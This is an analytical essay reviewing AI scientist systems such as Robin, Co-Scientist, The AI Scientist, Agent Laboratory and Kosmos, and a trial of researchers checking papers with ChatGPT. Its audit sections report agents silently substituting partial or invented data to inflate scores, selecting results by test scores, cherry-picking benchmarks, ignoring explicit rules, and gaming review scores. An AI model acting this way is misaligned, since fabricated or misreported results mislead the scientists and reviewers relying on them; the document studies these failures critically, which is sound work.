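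A scientist then uploaded the measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis to do, and an agent called Finch wrote and ran the code. One drug that worked, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called rho kinase. At Robin's suggestion, the researchers repeated the experiment and measured which genes the treated cells had switched on. The gene ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats, was three times as active. Robin also proposed a second list of drugs. The researchers tested ten of them, and ripasudil worked best. It also blocks rho kinase, and doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma.

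By Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold. When a person analysed the same data, the increase was 1.75-fold.

That is a huge difference for one data set. The two analyses agree that the drug helps, but a reader who wants to know how much has to choose between a 650% rise and a 75% rise. Ghareeb and colleagues give the human figure in brackets after Finch's and do not dwell on it. They do say that analysts of this kind of data must choose cut-offs, and that people choose differently. It is easy to see how a cut-off could have this effect. If a strict one counts 2% of the control cells and 15% of the treated cells as having swallowed beads, the ratio is 7.5. If a looser one counts 40% and 70%, the ratio is 1.75. (These percentages are invented.)

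To guard against such choices, Robin runs Finch up to ten times on the same data and looks for consensus. This catches accidents in a single run, but the runs share a model and a prompt, and probably use similar cut-offs. Ten runs therefore provide much less independent evidence than ten analysts would, just as a panel of similar AI judges provides only a few votes' worth. Finch also depends heavily on experts to write its prompts. An independent human analysis seems indispensable at present for claims about the size of an effect, and FutureHouse deserves credit for doing and publishing one.

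Ripasudil was a natural drug for Robin to try. Robin's search had found a paper in which Y-27632, which blocks the same enzyme as ripasudil, improved uptake in sluggish cells from human donors, and researchers had already suggested rho kinase inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues claim that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form because of their effect on uptake. The novelty is modest, though the dabrafenib case suggests that it can take a decade for someone to make a modest connection. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second hit, KL001, which acts on the body clock and is perhaps the more surprising of the two.

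In the final paper, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) go further than the preprint and mention validation in primary human cells, which come fairly directly from a donor. These cells are a better model of the eye than the long-lived cell line in the preprint's gene experiment, but no patient has better sight as a result of this work. Researchers would still need to show that the cells also swallow real photoreceptor debris and keep doing so for months, and that enough of the drug reaches the back of the eye, since glaucoma drops work at the front. A trial would then have to follow patients for a year or more, because the disease progresses slowly.

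### The answer Imperial already had

Google DeepMind's most famous example of Co-Scientist's work involves no new experiment. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade on a question about bacteria, and his group had an unpublished answer. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched his group's. Penadés was so startled that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

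The question was about viruses that infect bacteria, called phages. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each tail fits only some species. Bacteria also contain stretches of DNA called phage satellites, which can spread to other bacteria only with the help of a phage. *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation*, a 2026 review, explains that many satellites carry genes for toxins or drug resistance. Penadés wanted to know how one family of satellites had spread to so many different species. His group concluded that the satellites use tails from different phages, and that each new tail lets them enter new species.

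Much of this had already been published. A 2023 meeting report, *"French Phage Network" Annual Conference*, describes satellites that spread by hijacking the shells of phages. In the same year, Penadés's own group published a paper on a family that makes its own shells and takes only the tails from phages. According to *New Scientist*, the material given to Co-Scientist included that paper. The paper did not include the last step, that satellites can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, including tails that fit other species. The group found this out later, having assumed that a satellite could use only the tails of a phage in the same cell.

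So the system had the information about the stolen tails and had to connect it with the jump between species. This connection had not been obvious to the specialists, perhaps because of their assumption about the single cell, though it might be to a reader who knows what tails do. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that Co-Scientist put them together. He also said that other AI systems he tried had failed to do this.

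Agreement with a hidden answer is real evidence because it rules out simple copying, provided nothing leaked, and is much harder to achieve than agreement with a textbook. But this was one problem, and the person who posed it knew the answer. Someone who knows the answer can unintentionally give a lot away by choosing which background to mention and which papers to attach. People also tend to hear about the cases that worked, so the Imperial account would be the same even if twenty laboratories had tried this and nineteen had received plausible nonsense.

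A stronger test would look like CASP, the blind competition for predicting protein structures. Organisers could collect a hundred unpublished findings from different laboratories, have someone who doesn't know the answers write the questions, and count how often the top-ranked hypothesis is correct.

Penadés's group did the validation, establishing by experiment that the satellites use the tails of other phages. If Co-Scientist had offered the hypothesis at the start, it would have been one of five, and the group would still have had to run the experiments. Google DeepMind says the insight would have saved the team years, which may be true of the time spent on wrong ideas but can't be true of the time spent on proof. "A good hypothesis, independently reached" seems a better description of this kind of match than "discovery". Penadés told the BBC that his group had begun to work on another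 of the five hypotheses, which it had never considered. That will be a fairer test of Co-Scientist, because nobody knew the answer in advance.

### Older ways to choose a drug

Critics also object that neither project compared its agents with established computational methods for repurposing drugs. One kind looks for a drug whose effect on gene activity is the opposite of the disease's. Another learns from a large network of known links between drugs, genes and diseases to predict missing ones. Both are inexpensive to run and can rank thousands of drugs.

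The objection is a good one. If a network model from several years ago would also have ranked vorinostat or ripasudil near the top, the language model has added little beyond a readable explanation, though the agents look much better if the older model would have ranked those drugs around 900th. FutureHouse has a partial reply, since Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin's advance is to join steps that earlier tools handled separately. A network model can't choose a laboratory test, read the results and revise its list. This answers the objection as far as automation goes, but it doesn't support the claim that the agents pick good drugs. A simple way to test that claim would be to put the top five drugs from each method through the same assay, without telling the experimenters which method chose which drug.

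### What thirty tests can find

Comparisons like this matter because a laboratory can run only a limited number of experiments, and how much it gets from them depends on how well they are chosen. A made-up example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 (2%) are true. A filter, such as a tournament, a panel of experts or both, keeps 80% of the true hypotheses and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 16 true and 98 false hypotheses, so 14% of the remaining 114 are true. If the laboratory can run 30 tests and picks hypotheses at random from the 114, it will find about four true ones.

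The filter makes each test seven times as productive, since 30 tests without it would find only 0.6 true hypotheses on average. But six out of every seven hypotheses that pass the filter are still false, even though it rejects nine in ten false ones, because there were so many false ones to start with. About 12 true hypotheses remain on the untested pile, and the filter has rejected another four.

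If the filter kept 2% of the false hypotheses instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged, about 20 false ones would survive alongside the 16 true ones, and 30 tests would find 13 or 14 of the true ones. With ten times as many hypotheses and the original filter, 30 tests would still find about four, because the proportions would stay the same, unless the larger pool made a stricter filter possible.

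Nobody knows the base rate of true hypotheses or the accuracy of the filter for Co-Scientist or Robin. Three hits in five tests might mean that the filter was excellent, or that the base rate was high because the assay was easy to pass. To estimate how many true hypotheses a filter discards, researchers would have to test some of its rejects. This is a lot to ask of a laboratory that can run only 30 tests, but it would be worth using five of them this way.

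The published work shows the same imbalance. Robin's experiments covered one disease, but it also generated hypotheses for ten others. AACR cites the team's estimate that Robin cut the work needed before an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two.

### More laboratories, and faster ones

Google DeepMind wants governments to expand laboratory capacity. It suggests that public research bodies rent bench space and instrument time to people with computational predictions to test, and it has set up its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London. It also wants public money for automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. Google DeepMind would benefit, because AI systems that generate hypotheses are more valuable when more laboratories can test those hypotheses. The proposal is still reasonable,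 because many scientists already struggle to get enough time on instruments.

In the example, tripling the laboratory's capacity from 30 tests to 90 raises the yield from about four true hypotheses to between 12 and 13. Improving the filter raises the yield slightly more and would probably be cheaper, but no one knows how to do it, whereas laboratories can be expanded with existing knowledge.

Suppose robots made tests so cheap that the laboratory could skip the filter and test all 1,000 hypotheses. If the test detected 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly passed 5% of the false ones, the laboratory would get 16 true positives and 49 false ones, so three quarters of its positive results would be wrong. If it tested only the 114 hypotheses that passed the filter, it would get about 13 true positives and 5 false ones. Careful selection is therefore still necessary when testing is cheap. Every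 positive result also needs a second test of a different kind, because a robot that repeats the first test will mostly reproduce its errors.

Automation also speeds up some parts of an experiment more than others. Each run of Robin's bead assay takes about four hours, so a robot could test hundreds of drugs in a week, but automation would not have settled which cut-off to use. A-Lab had a similar problem when its robots made compounds faster than its software could correctly identify them. A drug must then be tested in animals and later in people, and robots can do little to speed up those stages. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, a number that Ghareeb and colleagues say has not grown in a decade, and most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If cell tests come to cost a tenth as much and nothing else changes, they will produce ten times as many promising results without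 increasing the number of trials.

The outlook is less bleak for repurposed drugs, which can skip some early safety work. Capacity helps most where a quick test is a good predictor of the outcome people care about, which is more often the case for an industrial enzyme than for a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

A cheaper remedy would be to keep negative results. Both *Nature* papers call for access to them, as well as for links to automated laboratories, according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026). Journals seldom publish results for drugs that had no effect, so an agent that learns from the literature will overestimate how often drugs work. Using Peltz's two unsuccessful choices, the two leukaemia drugs that failed and the less successful candidates from Robin's two rounds to inform the next ranking could reduce the share of false hypotheses that get through. Fang,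 Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, propose that AI systems keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis it tested, while scientists decide which experiments to run. The review describes the present loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal", which is a fair description of both Co-Scientist and Robin, given that Robin has completed the loop only twice.

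## Audits of AI scientist systems: what the finished paper hides

Machine-learning experiments run on a computer, so an AI scientist system can go from an idea to a finished paper without human help, whereas a drug hypothesis has to be tested in a laboratory. The system can also save a log trace, a record of what it tried, ran, discarded and reported, but reviewers and readers usually see only the paper.

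The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with several universities. Given a topic, it proposes ideas, compares them with the literature, writes and runs code, and writes up the results. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One manuscript, reporting a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as planned from the start, so the common claim that the workshop accepted it is not quite right.

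The result is real but modest. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three papers of typical quality would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The team's own reviewers judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues correctly point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others. But the workshop's reviewers never saw those others, and their quality matters for judging what the system usually produces.

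### Invented symbols

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined the steps behind such papers by auditing Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, two open-source systems that can each carry out a whole machine-learning study. Both ran on their default language models, except that The AI Scientist used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because Anthropic was withdrawing the default model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

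The audit used an invented task in which a hidden rule determines whether a row of coloured shapes is accepted or rejected. A rule combines several conditions, for example that the row contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red. The AI scientist system has to design a program that learns from labelled examples which rows to accept.

A language model may have seen the answers to a well-known data set during training, or may choose the data set only because it is popular. Both are unlikely with symbols that the auditors made up. Because the auditors knew the rules and built the data themselves, they could also work out what score an honest study could reach.

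Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. A program learns from the training data. Researchers use the validation data to choose between versions of the program, and the test data to score the final version. The test score is a fair estimate of how the program will perform on new data only if the test data did not influence the earlier choices.

### Easy benchmarks and missing data

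A benchmark is a standard data set for comparing methods, and a researcher can make a weak method look good by choosing easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 benchmarks in five levels of difficulty and asked them to pick four. They gave the benchmarks random five-letter names to hide the difficulty and changed the order with every run. They also showed the systems a "best earlier score" for each benchmark, which they had set higher for the easier benchmarks.

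Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice of four would do that about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the earlier scores lowered the figure only to 79.6%. Because the list was in random order, picking the first four didn't favour easy benchmarks, but a user who happened to list the easy ones first would unknowingly get an easy study.

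The AI Scientist named its benchmarks in only about a third of its 1,000 research plans. When it could see the earlier scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it could not. The instructions make this apparent cherry-picking hard to interpret. The system was asked to explain how the benchmarks suited its algorithm's strengths, which invites a favourable choice. It was also asked to improve on the earlier scores, and a benchmark with a high score leaves less room for improvement, so it may simply have favoured high numbers.

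The auditors then checked for data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training. They reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every reversed label, so it would score 80% or 70%. A score clearly above that would suggest the system had seen the test labels.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist peeked at the test data in any of its 20 runs. (Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that they did, but the paper's results don't support this.) However, The AI Scientist scored above the limit five times, with three perfect scores. Its code showed that it did so by using only part of the supplied data or making up its own data set. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose the change in its papers on them. The AI Scientist's papers sometimes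 did not disclose it either. A reader would therefore assume that a score of 100% came from the benchmark.

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Shah said that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper's account is milder. In the one case where it gives the system's reason for inventing data, the reason in the logs is faster training or prototyping. The difference matters for judging an agent's motive, if it has one, but the published score is equally misleading in both cases.

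Luo and colleagues also looked for selective reporting of measures. They defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then reversed labels to lower one of the scores. In one setting a simple program scored 66.6% on the shape measure and 61.6% on the colour measure, so a system could look better by reporting only the shape measure.

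The auditors found no sign that either system did this deliberately. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it had the higher score. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither of the requested measures in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, such as the F1 score or the training loss. A reader could easily mistake these arbitrary choices for considered ones.

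### Picking the winner by its test score

Both systems produce several candidate studies and use an automatic scoring step, called a reward function, to decide which to develop or report. The most serious finding is that this step has access to the test scores, so the systems can choose studies based on their results.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the test scores affect the choice, using 20 research projects from each system. Each project had five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They ran the selection ten times per project, for 200 trials per system. Then they swapped the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst score and the worst candidate the best, and ran the selection again. Everything else stayed the same, so a selector that relied on training and validation results would have chosen as before.

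| Candidate selected, ranked by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose the worst candidate with the original scores, but chose it in almost half of the trials after the scores were swapped. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the best candidate more often than any other candidate.

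The swap creates an unusual situation, because a program that does very well on validation data rarely does badly on test data from the same source. A human researcher who saw this would suspect a bug, and should look for it rather than promote the candidate with the best test score. The experiment is good evidence that test scores drive the selection, but it doesn't measure how much this selection inflates the results in a typical paper.

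Suppose a system tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 1,000 test items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 72.7%. The paper can then report a 2.7-point improvement over an older method with the same true accuracy, and although every number in it would be correct, the improvement would be due to chance.

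With 200 methods, the winner would score about 74%, and an agent can try that many far more easily than a doctoral student can. A smaller test set would inflate the winning score further. With 100 items, the best of 20 methods would score between 78% and 79%, which is another reason to worry about systems that use only part of the data without reporting it. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because methods tested on the same items tend to get the same ones wrong. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the best of 20 would average 71.9% on the larger test set.

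Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on validation data and using the test data once, or by scoring the winner again on fresh items, where it would average 70%. A reader who knows the system tried 20 methods can also discount the result, but the paper may mention only one, so the reader needs the log to see how many were tried.

### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues tested how much the logs help. For each of the four problems, they assembled 200 research projects from the two systems, half with the problem and half without. Some problems were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them by hand, for example by changing the code so that test data entered the training set. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project.

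Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the log traces and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 67% of projects with selection after seeing results, up from 32% with the paper alone, and 83% of projects with data leakage, up from 47%.

This is strong evidence that the paper alone is not enough for this kind of detector, but the improved version is still poor. It flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a particular problem, more than three quarters of its warnings about that problem would be false alarms. The experiment also added logs and code together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and it did not test human reviewers. The published instructions for detecting selection after seeing results end by asking about data leakage, apparently by mistake. If the model received them in that form, the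 results may understate how useful the logs are for detecting this problem.

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every paper that an AI scientist system writes. This seems right, since a log is easy to store and nobody can reconstruct it later. But a log covers only what happened inside the system. If a researcher runs the system five times and submits the best paper, they have made the same kind of selection, and even a complete and accurate log of that paper's run won't show it.

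### The developers' replies

Samuel Schmidgall of Johns Hopkins University, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the audit's core findings "worth taking seriously" and added that such systems already carry many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, said that his team does not advocate publishing the output as is. Both positions are reasonable, but they rely on a human supervisor, who will miss much of what the audit found if they read only the draft, as researchers under pressure to publish may well do.

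Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tokyo raise a different objection in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. They note that the audit covered early systems without modern coding agents. Their system, Jr. AI Scientist, uses Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and starts from an existing paper and its code. An AI reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 for papers by the second version of The AI Scientist.

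The objection is fair about the age of the systems, but the better scores don't resolve the audit's concerns, because an AI reviewer that reads only the paper can't see what the paper leaves out. Jr. AI Scientist's workflow may encourage the same bias. The system revises its method up to 50 times and moves on as soon as one version outperforms the original. If every version is exactly as good as the original and has an independent 50% chance of scoring higher by luck, the system will find an apparent improvement within five attempts 97% of the time. Scoring the final version on data not used during the revisions would expose this. Miyai and colleagues openly report other risks they met during development, including fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect and ways of gaming review scores.

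Yamada and colleagues report that newer language models write better papers, but they judged the papers with their own automated reviewer. This reviewer approved about half of the papers the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in a comparable study approved 17%.

### Newer agents

Nobody seems to have repeated the four tests on newer systems, although other studies have looked at how newer agents work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (July 2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than those in the audit. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

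The research team then spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They had also ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time. Their own AI reviews had raised many of the experts' objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the substitution of synthetic data for real data has persisted beyond at least one generation of models. Reading the logs would be hard to adopt as a routine check, since few journals could spend fifty hours on one paper.

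Schmidgall has also helped lead a project that keeps records as the research is done. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, about two thirds of them on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

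Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* supports the audit's main point, reporting that running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers of the text had missed. The ledger is an advance because a reader can trace a number to its source and would soon notice an invented data set. It is less useful against selecting results after seeing them. Each of 20 test scores can be linked correctly to its file while the paper reports only the highest, so a ledger also has to list the numbers that the paper left out.

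### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

A log can also show whether an agent's conclusion follows from its own findings. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on eight kinds of task, from running simulations to identifying unknown compounds. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In a sample of 626 log traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgments and marked the links between them. Experts who reviewed 25 of the traces agreed with almost 96% of its labels.

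In one trace, an agent tried to identify a compound from its spectrum, the pattern of signals that its atoms produce. The agent's candidate should have produced a certain signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from only three. The agent wrote that this ruled the candidate out. Two messages later it submitted the same candidate as its final answer, remarking that simulations can have errors. Someone who had the solution but saw only the agent's answer would know that it was wrong, but not that the agent had already found the reason.

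The agent left evidence unused in 68% of the traces. In 53% it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. It revised its position after a refutation in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

The 68% figure is the share of traces that contain at least one result the agent collected but never used, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. A longer trace therefore has more chances to count. This probably helps to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, left evidence unused in 81% of its traces and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35%, since Claude made more tool calls. Claude revised its beliefs after a refutation in 41% of traces, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate of unused evidence was also higher in routine workflows (82%), where an unused result may be harmless, than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%). The low rate of repeated independent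 tests is more troubling, because a longer trace gives an agent more opportunities to run them.

Agents also had trouble recovering from errors. Ríos-García and colleagues took some tasks that agents normally solved between 20% and 80% of the time and restarted them from near the end of an earlier failed attempt. When the task was to identify a compound or the ions in a solution, at most 12% of these restarts succeeded.

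All three models are now old, but *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) suggests that agents disregard evidence partly because they rely on what they already know. In the study, Claude and GPT agents used data to answer questions about genes. When the researchers reversed the evidence in the data, the agents followed the reversed evidence in only 58% of runs. When the researchers also hid the genes' names, the agents followed it in 93%.

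The agents could evidently analyse the data, but when they recognised a gene they often relied on what they already knew. Without any data, they could answer 87% of the questions when the gene names were visible, but only 27%, close to guessing, when the names were hidden. Hiding the names hardly changed their accuracy with the data. Relying on prior knowledge is sometimes sensible, since a biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-established fact, but it is a serious weakness in discovery, where the important data are often the ones that contradict what people believe. The result also supports Luo and colleagues' decision to invent their symbols, since a test with familiar material can mostly measure memory.

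### Kosmos, statement by statement

Kosmos is an AI scientist system from Edison Scientific, a company whose scientists include several of Robin's developers. It takes a data set and a goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either a publication or the code behind it. These citations provide a partial log trace, which makes the reports unusually easy to audit.

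In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports by their own analysis or literature search. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature, and 57.9% for those that combined or interpreted results. The paper gives percentages but not counts for the three types. Only 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 fit both the percentages and the total. With only 19 interpretive statements, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative.

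A scientific conclusion usually rests on several statements, so it is less likely to be fully correct than any one of them. If a conclusion needs five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32%. The chance is 46% for five statements from data analysis, but 31% for four of those and one interpretation, and most real conclusions include at least one interpretation. For a 90% chance that all five are right, each would have to be right about 98% of the time.

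The errors are probably not independent. If one mislabelled column in the data makes several statements wrong at once, the mistakes will be concentrated in fewer conclusions, and more than 32% of conclusions will have all five statements right. A conclusion can also be true even if one of the statements offered for it is false. When five statements each support the conclusion separately, one error does little damage. Scientists try to arrange their evidence this way, but Ríos-García and colleagues rarely found this kind of support.

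Accuracy per statement also doesn't measure selection. An average Kosmos run includes about 200 separate analyses and literature searches, while the three or four findings in a report draw on eight or nine each, or 24 to 36 in total. To judge whether a pattern is statistically significant, a reader needs to know how many patterns Kosmos looked for, even though most of the unused work may have been dull or redundant. People made selections too. In a study of a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, the team compared the reports from an early and a late stage of the run, preferred the early one because its story was more cohesive, and rewrote its titles and summaries before Kosmos produced the final version.

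Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. They see its value in finding leads for people to check. They assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis, so repeating all the work behind one report would take roughly 50 to 70 hours. Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a run did about six months' work. Even if that estimate is several times too high, checking a report would take much less time than doing the research from scratch. A scientist with only one afternoon to check a report should start with the interpretive statements, which are the most likely to be wrong.

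## Researchers checking results with ChatGPT: the AI replication games

A scientist checking a paper or an agent's report may well use a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams and asking them to look for problems in published social science. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work. Cheaper checking would be welcome, since reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, and the American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on its data editor's work.

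### A day with someone else's code

The trial consisted of seven one-day events, called the AI replication games, held between February and November 2024. Participants ranged from master's students to professors. They received co-authorship of the paper as a reward, regardless of how well their team did.

The organisers formed teams of about three people who used the same statistical program, either Stata or R, and chose at random how each team would work. At 9 a.m. every team received an article from a leading economics, political science or psychology journal, along with its data and code. At each event, two of the articles contained coding errors that the organisers had found earlier and kept secret.

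Teams had seven hours for three tasks. They first tried to reproduce a few numbers that mattered to the article's main claims. The organisers had already done this by changing little more than the file paths, so it was easy for anyone who could run the code. Teams also looked for coding errors and proposed and ran two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion still holds under a different reasonable analytical choice.

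The AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT and asked it to do each task. If ChatGPT couldn't run the analysis, they ran the code it wrote on their own computers. The organisers relied on these teams' honesty.

Without AI, 31 of 33 teams (94%) reproduced the numbers. With ChatGPT as an assistant, 32 of 35 (91%) did, and with ChatGPT in the lead, 13 of 35 (37%) did. The AI-led teams that succeeded took about three hours on average, and the others about an hour and a half. Every human-only and AI-assisted team proposed at least one good robustness check, compared with 83% of AI-led teams.

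So far ChatGPT had made no difference as an assistant, but human-only and AI-assisted teams differed in how many errors they found. Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the claims under test, for example by distorting the outcome variable. Human-only teams found an average of 1.70 major errors, AI-assisted teams 0.74 and AI-led teams 0.23. For minor errors the averages were 1.00, 1.40 and 0.69, in the same order. The table gives the differences adjusted for team size, seniority, event, software and attendance, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

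| Outcome per team | AI-assisted compared with human-only | AI-led compared with human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the numbers | −2 points (−14 to +11) | −59 points (−77 to −41) |
| Major errors found | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Minor errors found | +0.31 (−0.46 to +1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to +0.37) |
| Errors in preparing the data | 0.00 (−0.53 to +0.53) | −0.41 (−0.99 to +0.17) |
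| Errors in the regression analysis | −0.60 (−1.26 to +0.06) | −0.89 (−1.52 to −0.25) |
| Transcription errors | −0.34 (−1.02 to +0.34) | −0.65 (−1.25 to −0.05) |
| False errors reported | −0.36 (−0.97 to +0.26) | +0.22 (−0.72 to +1.16) |
| Share of known errors missed | +4 points (−5 to +14) | +15 points (+7 to +24) |

Major errors are the only outcome for which the difference between AI-assisted and human-only teams is clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect is probably real, but its exact size is too uncertain to rely on. The interval runs from a loss of less than a fifth of the major errors that human-only teams found to a loss of all of them. Without the adjustment, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if ChatGPT had no effect) is 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. With the adjustment, it is 0.006, which a strict correction for the seven outcomes in the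 main analysis would raise to 0.042.

The comparison by type of error is exploratory. AI-assisted teams were as good as human-only teams at finding mistakes in data preparation, such as badly merged files. They were perhaps worse at finding mistakes in the regressions, such as control variables that don't match the ones the article describes. In an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur and colleagues reported that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors than AI-led teams. In the published version, the adjusted gap is 0.3 and could easily be due to chance.

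On average, the teams missed 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. Based on the differences in the table, human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. ChatGPT's help therefore looks harmful compared with human-only teams, which themselves did poorly. Peer reviewers also miss most planted errors, and Gusev and Bernal Neira note that training reviewers helped little.

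On this measure, the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams is small and may not exist. The gap in major errors may look larger because teams also found errors that the organisers had not known about, and because a few human-only teams found a great many. (The standard deviation for human-only teams was 2.6 major errors, well above their mean.)

### Misplaced trust or missing time

The researchers may have missed problems because ChatGPT made them complacent, which would be automation bias, but researchers can also miss problems for reasons unrelated to trust.

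Suppose an article describes its sample as all workers, but the code drops everyone with no recorded income. One team asks ChatGPT whether the sample is right and accepts its incorrect answer that it is. Another team pastes in the whole file and asks for errors. ChatGPT flags only two untidy lines, so the team corrects them and stops looking. A third team runs out of time before it opens the file. All three teams miss the error and hand in the same report, but the third shows no automation bias.

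AI-assisted teams showed little sign of accepting wrong output. ChatGPT can invent errors as well as miss them, and a team that trusted it too readily would have reported the invented ones. AI-assisted teams reported slightly fewer false errors than human-only teams, although the interval includes a small increase. They also reproduced the numbers about as often as human-only teams, but this is weaker evidence because they would have noticed if a wrong result didn't match the published figures.

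The results fit somewhat better with the explanation that participants failed to look for errors. In focus groups, AI-assisted participants said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, while they kept control of the ideas. Even with that control, people who don't trace the routine code themselves may not notice what it does. The focus groups are only suggestive, since they involved 25 people who had already heard the main results.

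Other evidence counts against overreliance. When Brodeur and colleagues divided the AI-assisted teams by how many prompts they had written, those that wrote fewer prompts found fewer errors, both major and minor. None of these differences was statistically significant, and keen teams may both write more prompts and look harder for errors.

The effect may also come largely from people who used Stata. Human-only Stata teams found significantly more major errors than every other group. ChatGPT was probably weaker at Stata than at R, because much less Stata code is public, so the AI-assisted Stata teams may have wasted effort on a tool poorly suited to Stata. If the cause were a general habit of deferring to ChatGPT, it would presumably have affected R users just as much.

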